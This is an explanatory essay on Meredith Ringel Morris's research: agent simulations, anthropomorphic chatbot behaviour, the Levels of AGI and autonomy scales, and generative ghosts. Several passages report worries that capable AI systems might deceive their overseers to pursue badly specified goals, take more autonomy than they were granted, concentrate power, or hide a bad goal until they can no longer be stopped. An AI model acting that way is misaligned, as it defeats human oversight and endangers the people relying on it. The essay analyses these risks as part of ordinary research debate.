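To test the design, the researchers interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. The full system scored 29.9 on a scale designed for ranking game players. It scored 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 without reflection, planning or the diary. Online workers who played the characters themselves scored 23.0, but they were not actors or writers, so the system was not tested against people at their best.

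The team also told one character to hold a Valentine's Day party and watched what happened over two simulated days. The characters spread the invitations and asked each other on dates. Only five of the 12 invited came, but they arrived on time. The characters also made odd mistakes, such as walking into shops that had closed, and were politer than real people. The results come from a single run, which cost thousands of dollars.

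Simulated people may behave believably without acting as real people would, which matters if designers or governments want to test ideas on them. To study this, Park, Morris and others interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They gave the transcripts to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as each person would. Its answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the researchers put the model's accuracy at 85% of people's own consistency (69 ÷ 81). This is much better evidence than a believable party, but it covers only people who had already given a long interview, and mostly what they say, which is easier to predict than how they would behave in a group.

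### How human do chatbots seem?

Like the simulated townspeople, ordinary chatbots can seem human, whether or not anyone wants them to. Lujain Ibrahim led a Google DeepMind study of this, *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), which Morris co-authored. (To anthropomorphise something is to treat it as human.) The researchers looked for 14 behaviours, including claims to have feelings, a body or a personal history, expressions of empathy, and the use of "I".

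Most chatbot tests at the time covered only one exchange. Ibrahim and her colleagues had a second language model play the user through conversations of five exchanges, in settings that ranged from career advice to friendship, and used other models to label the chatbot's behaviour. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four behaved similarly, mostly saying "I" and building a relationship with the user, for instance by expressing empathy and telling users that their feelings made sense. Most of the 14 behaviours first appeared after more than one exchange, so a test with a single question would have missed them.

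A simulated user may not react as a person would, so the researchers also had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot. Some got a version that often showed the 14 behaviours, and others got one that seldom did. People saw the first version as more human-like, which supports the idea that these behaviours affect what users think they are talking to.

All four models are now old, so the results are of little use for judging current ones. The method is more useful, because a developer can rerun it on each new model without recruiting another thousand people. The findings also suggest that stopping chatbots from claiming to have bodies or childhoods would not be enough. Warmth was far more common, and it is harder to object to, because many users like it and a chatbot can be sympathetic without saying anything false about itself. Ibrahim and her colleagues did not say how much warmth is desirable. The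 right amount may well differ between a career adviser, a companion and what Morris calls a generative ghost, an AI agent that represents someone who has died.

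## What does she argue about AGI and its risks?

Morris thinks that AI may soon match people at most cognitive tasks, and that the danger will depend on how people choose to use it as well as on how capable it is. In *AGI is Coming... Is HCI Ready?*, a talk at the University of British Columbia, she described how she went from doubting AGI to believing it would arrive within a decade.

### What counts as AGI?

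Researchers had used the term for years without agreeing on what it meant. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine earlier definitions and related ideas. All eight of them worked at Google DeepMind, and one was Shane Legg, who had helped to make the term popular. They presented the paper in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In their view, a good definition should follow six principles:

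1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It need not be conscious or think like a person.
2. Look at both the range of tasks and how well the system does them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could do so many things. Morris and her colleagues replied that range isn't enough if the answers are unreliable.
3. Leave out physical tasks, but include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
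4. Count what a system could do, even if nobody has put it to work. Laws or ethical concerns may keep a capable system out of a job.
5. Test it on things that people value in real life, including those that are hard to score.
6. Grade the whole path to AGI instead of choosing one finishing line.

The scheme is a grid of performance against generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English.

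| Level | Standard | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
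| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

In the fifth version of the paper, they renamed Level 4 "Exceptional".

To be rated at a given level, a general system has to meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In 2023, the leading chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and getting facts right, so they were Emerging overall. Models have improved so much since then that these ratings are out of date. Morris and her colleagues thought Competent AGI was closest to what most people meant by AGI.

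For example, Morris and her colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as a narrow system at the Expert level. It was narrow because it only made pictures, and Expert because those pictures were better than most people could draw. They didn't rate it Virtuoso because it gave hands the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users struggled to write prompts that got the best out of it.

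But this example doesn't follow the paper's own rule, which defines Expert as at least the 90th percentile of *skilled* adults. Most people can't draw well, and DALL-E 2 might have rated lower against professional illustrators. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, also found the link between percentiles and levels underspecified. It also criticized the lack of a fixed procedure for revising the levels, which leaves Google DeepMind with a lot of influence over a scale that people might use to judge its own models.

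The grid's division of generality into just two columns is another weakness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five grades instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to treating generality as all or nothing. A system that could do the work of a lawyer and an accountant but nothing else would be hard to place in the grid.

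### Capability and autonomy

Morris and her colleagues graded autonomy on a second, separate scale, because the same model can pose different risks depending on how much people let it do. This scale also starts at 0, where people do everything themselves.

For example, a model that can write software is a tool at Level 1, where it finishes the line a programmer is typing, and a consultant at Level 2, where it writes a whole function on request. At Level 3 it is a collaborator, and the two plan the program together. At Level 4 it is an "expert" (a different sense from the Expert level of performance), and it leads while the programmer gives feedback. At Level 5 it is an agent and does the whole job alone.

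Each step adds risks. People who use AI as a tool may lose their own skills, people who consult it may trust it too much, and people who collaborate with it may become attached to it. AI that acts as an expert could put large numbers of people out of work, and AI agents might pursue the wrong goals or concentrate power in a few hands.

In the paper's terms, greater capability "unlocks" more autonomy, but people don't have to use it. For example, even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a learner taking a driving test will still have to drive. Greater capability can also reduce some risks, since an Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes than an Emerging one. Morris and her colleagues expected the most extreme risks mainly at the top two levels, where a system that can outperform the people in charge of it might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal.

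This helps to explain why an HCI researcher led a paper about AGI. If risk depends on both a model's capability and how much control people keep, then safety involves interface designers as well as the people who build models.

The argument is sound, but people may grant a system autonomy before its capabilities justify it. Morris and colleagues thought full agents were likely to come with Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. Companies already sell agents that work for hours on their own, without first showing that the agents have reached that level. A system might also take more autonomy than anyone gave it. As *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) points out, the levels describe how people choose to deploy a system, not its capacity to direct itself. Giving an agent a small, closely supervised job limits the risk only if the agent sticks to that job.

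### Should AGI be the goal at all?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argued that the field would choose better goals without the idea of AGI. In their view, people who use the term for different things seem to agree when they don't. They also argued that a vague goal encourages bad science, because researchers can present almost any result as progress towards it. It can hide choices about values, they said, and the promise of a system that does everything lets developers put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted researchers to pursue several specific goals instead, and to give more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them.

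The Levels paper answers the first charge well, since it begins by setting out how the definitions differ. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves said in a footnote that Morris and her co-authors had avoided that problem. The paper also partly answers the charge of vagueness, because "Competent at simple coding" is easier to check than "close to AGI". A scale can also be useful to people who don't want anyone to build AGI, such as a regulator who needs to know when a dangerous system is near.

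The scheme covers values in less depth. Its tests should cover tasks that people value, but this leaves open which people. Morris's accessibility research had shown how easily developers leave disabled people out of such choices. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) lists the scheme among "purportedly deflationary" accounts of AGI, which start by offering a common language without specifying what AI should be for. That neutrality would be hard to maintain in practice, because once laboratories compete to reach the next level, the scale becomes a goal, whatever its designers intended.

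### From levels to tests

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues began *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) by saying that there was "no clear framework" for measuring that progress, although Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe had co-written both this paper and the 2023 one. The 2023 scheme named stages but had no test to show which stage a system had reached. It did not specify which tasks to include or how many a system had to pass. Its ratings were therefore informed estimates, and the paper did less than the word "operationalizing" in its title suggested. Burnell and his colleagues describe it as a first step.

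They split general intelligence into ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The test has three stages:

1. Give the system a wide range of tasks for each ability. The tasks should be private, so that it can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
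2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what share of those people the system beats on each ability, and show the ten results as a profile.

A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning but only 30% at metacognition. Averaging the scores would hide the weakness, and Burnell and his colleagues expect that a serious weakness in any of the ten abilities would leave a system unable to do some things most people can.

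The results won't correspond exactly to the old levels. Competent AGI had to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, whereas the new profile compares a system with adults in general on all ten abilities. The comparison group matters a lot, since a decent club chess player would beat most adults with a secondary education but lose to most serious tournament players. To test whether a system matches almost everyone, Burnell and colleagues preferred the 99th percentile to the highest score in the sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The old standard for Superhuman, "better than everyone", would be even harder to confirm.

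Many of the tests did not exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas with the largest gaps.

The framework also covers only what a system can do, and leaves its "propensities", such as a tendency to take risks, to other research. A profile could therefore show that a system was very capable without showing whether people could safely leave it unsupervised, a question that made up half of the 2023 argument.

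### Ghosts made with AI

Morris has applied the same idea, that risk depends on design as well as capability, to AI versions of the dead. She and Jed Brubaker, who studies technology and death at the University of Colorado Boulder, predicted in *Generative Ghosts* (2024) that making such agents may become common within our lifetimes. They published the paper at CHI in 2025.

A generative ghost produces new content in character and may also be able to carry out tasks. For example, it could give an opinion on an election held after the person it represents died. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's chatbot of his late father doesn't qualify because it answers only with exact quotes from what his father left behind.

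Designers of AI ghosts have seven main choices. They decide whether the person creates the ghost or someone else does, and whether it starts work before the death, perhaps by answering emails. They also decide whether to present it as the person or only as a representation of them. There may be one ghost or several for different audiences, and it may have a body or exist only as a chatbot. It may represent a pet instead of a person. The last choice is whether it changes over time. That choice would be painful for parents who make a ghost of a dead child, since they would have to decide whether it ever grows up.

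A ghost might comfort a family at a wedding, teach a widower to mend the kitchen tap, or preserve what Holocaust survivors remember. An author's ghost might go on writing and earn money for the children. But mourners might spend so much time with a ghost that they neglect the living. It might reveal an affair, correctly infer from someone's data that they were secretly gay, or make up something shameful that never happened. Criminals might steal a dead person's identity. If the company running the ghost goes out of business, the family could go through what Morris and Brubaker call a "second death".

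Mourners are more likely to mistake a ghost for the dead person if it claims to be that person, changes over time or has a body. Its notifications could draw people back into grief when they would rather be doing something else. A ghost that spoke of "your grandmother" in the third person could still pass on her recipes, though it might be less comforting.

Morris and Brubaker based this on news reports, start-ups and earlier research, not on a trial with mourners. People have long talked to the dead at gravesides, and researchers generally consider it healthy, but nobody knew how getting a reply would affect someone's grief. The warnings about mental health also come mostly from Western research and may apply less well where talking to one's ancestors is normal.

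### What can HCI contribute?

Morris (2025) set out a wider programme in "HCI for AGI", an article in *ACM Interactions*. She wanted HCI researchers to work on new interfaces and devices for advanced AI, and on how to design, evaluate and benchmark it and collect data for it. In her University of British Columbia talk, she asked how to build an interface for a system that may deceive its user, and how people can judge an answer when the method behind it is too complex or too unlike human thinking to follow. HCI researchers call the difficulty of telling what a system has done the "gulf of evaluation". The blind people in her caption study already faced this difficulty because they couldn't check the description against the photo, and with AGI everyone might face it.

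Her programme is not neutral about AGI. In her January 2026 lecture on the same subject, she said HCI could help bring about "progress toward and adoption of advanced AI" as well as reduce harm (Morris, 2026). Anyone who agrees with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues will first want to settle whether that progress is desirable.

Morris (2026) argued in her CSCW keynote, *Collaboration Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that CSCW, a field created to study how people work together, should also study how people work with AI, and perhaps how AI systems work with each other. Hundreds of millions of people use generative AI every day, and CSCW researchers know both social science and technology.

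Others object to calling this collaboration. The information scientists Chirag Shah and Lynda Tamine argued in 2025 that the metaphor misrepresents what happens and obscures questions of "agency, accountability, and labor", as quoted in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*. An AI agent that deletes the wrong file can't be held responsible the way a human colleague can. The responsibility lies with whoever built it or set it to work, and calling it a teammate makes that easier to forget.

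Morris's case for CSCW research on agents doesn't depend on whether an agent counts as a colleague. Someone supervising several agents needs to know what each has done and how to stop them from repeating each other's work. SearchTogether was designed to solve the same problems for people.

### A centre between hype, doom and denial

During her Paris residency in May 2026, Morris described three extremes in how people argue about AI, according to Paris IAS. "Hypers" are too optimistic about how fast AI will improve and spread, and often predict a life of leisure for everyone. "Doomers" are extremely pessimistic because they fear that AI threatens humanity's existence. "Deniers" insist that AI isn't really intelligent, argue about words instead of practical effects, and think the money spent on AI should go elsewhere. She planned to examine how the technology industry, universities and the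 media push people towards these positions.

Even a small chance of human extinction from AI would justify a great deal of caution. Developers train AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line, so they can't be sure what goals a system has learned. A system far more capable than its overseers could hide a bad goal until it was too late to stop it, and extinction can't be undone. Legg, Morris's co-author, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee's post saying that AI could end humanity had 142 million views on X, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that the company's chief executive had been giving similar warnings for years.

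The people Morris would probably call deniers also have a better case than her description suggests. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews other debates and makes the industry's present course look inevitable. If AGI is about to transform everything, questions about who profits and who loses their job can seem petty. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* acknowledges that AI is "a new force in the world", but predicts that its effects will come from imperfect technology meeting imperfect societies, not from an all-powerful AGI.

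Other descriptions of the debate are fairer to this group. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad Dialogue Across Differences* calls them skeptics who are concerned with how AI worsens existing inequalities. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, call them critical AI scholars. Morris has a point about anyone who only disputes whether AI is "intelligent", since a system can take over someone's job whether or not it is.

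It is also unclear what the centre would be. Hype is about how fast AI will improve, doom is about how dangerous it is, and denial is about whether it deserves the attention. Many people who fear extinction agree with those who hype AI that progress will be fast, so the three views don't fall on a single scale with a midpoint.

Some people who reject the extremes make definite claims. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, and challenge the idea that it threatens humanity's existence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp want the debate to focus on who is responsible for AI. Morris (2026) promised centrist views on key technology and policy issues in *AI Centrism*, the talk that opened her residency, but the announcement gave no forecast, risk estimate or policy of her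 own.

In her earlier work, Morris said that AGI is probably less than a decade away, that its risks depend partly on how much autonomy people grant it, and that the most capable systems might deceive the people in charge of them. These claims add up to a real position, but not obviously one between those of hypers and doomers. Her timetable is close to that of many hypers, and the possibility of deception is one of the main reasons doomers give for their fears.
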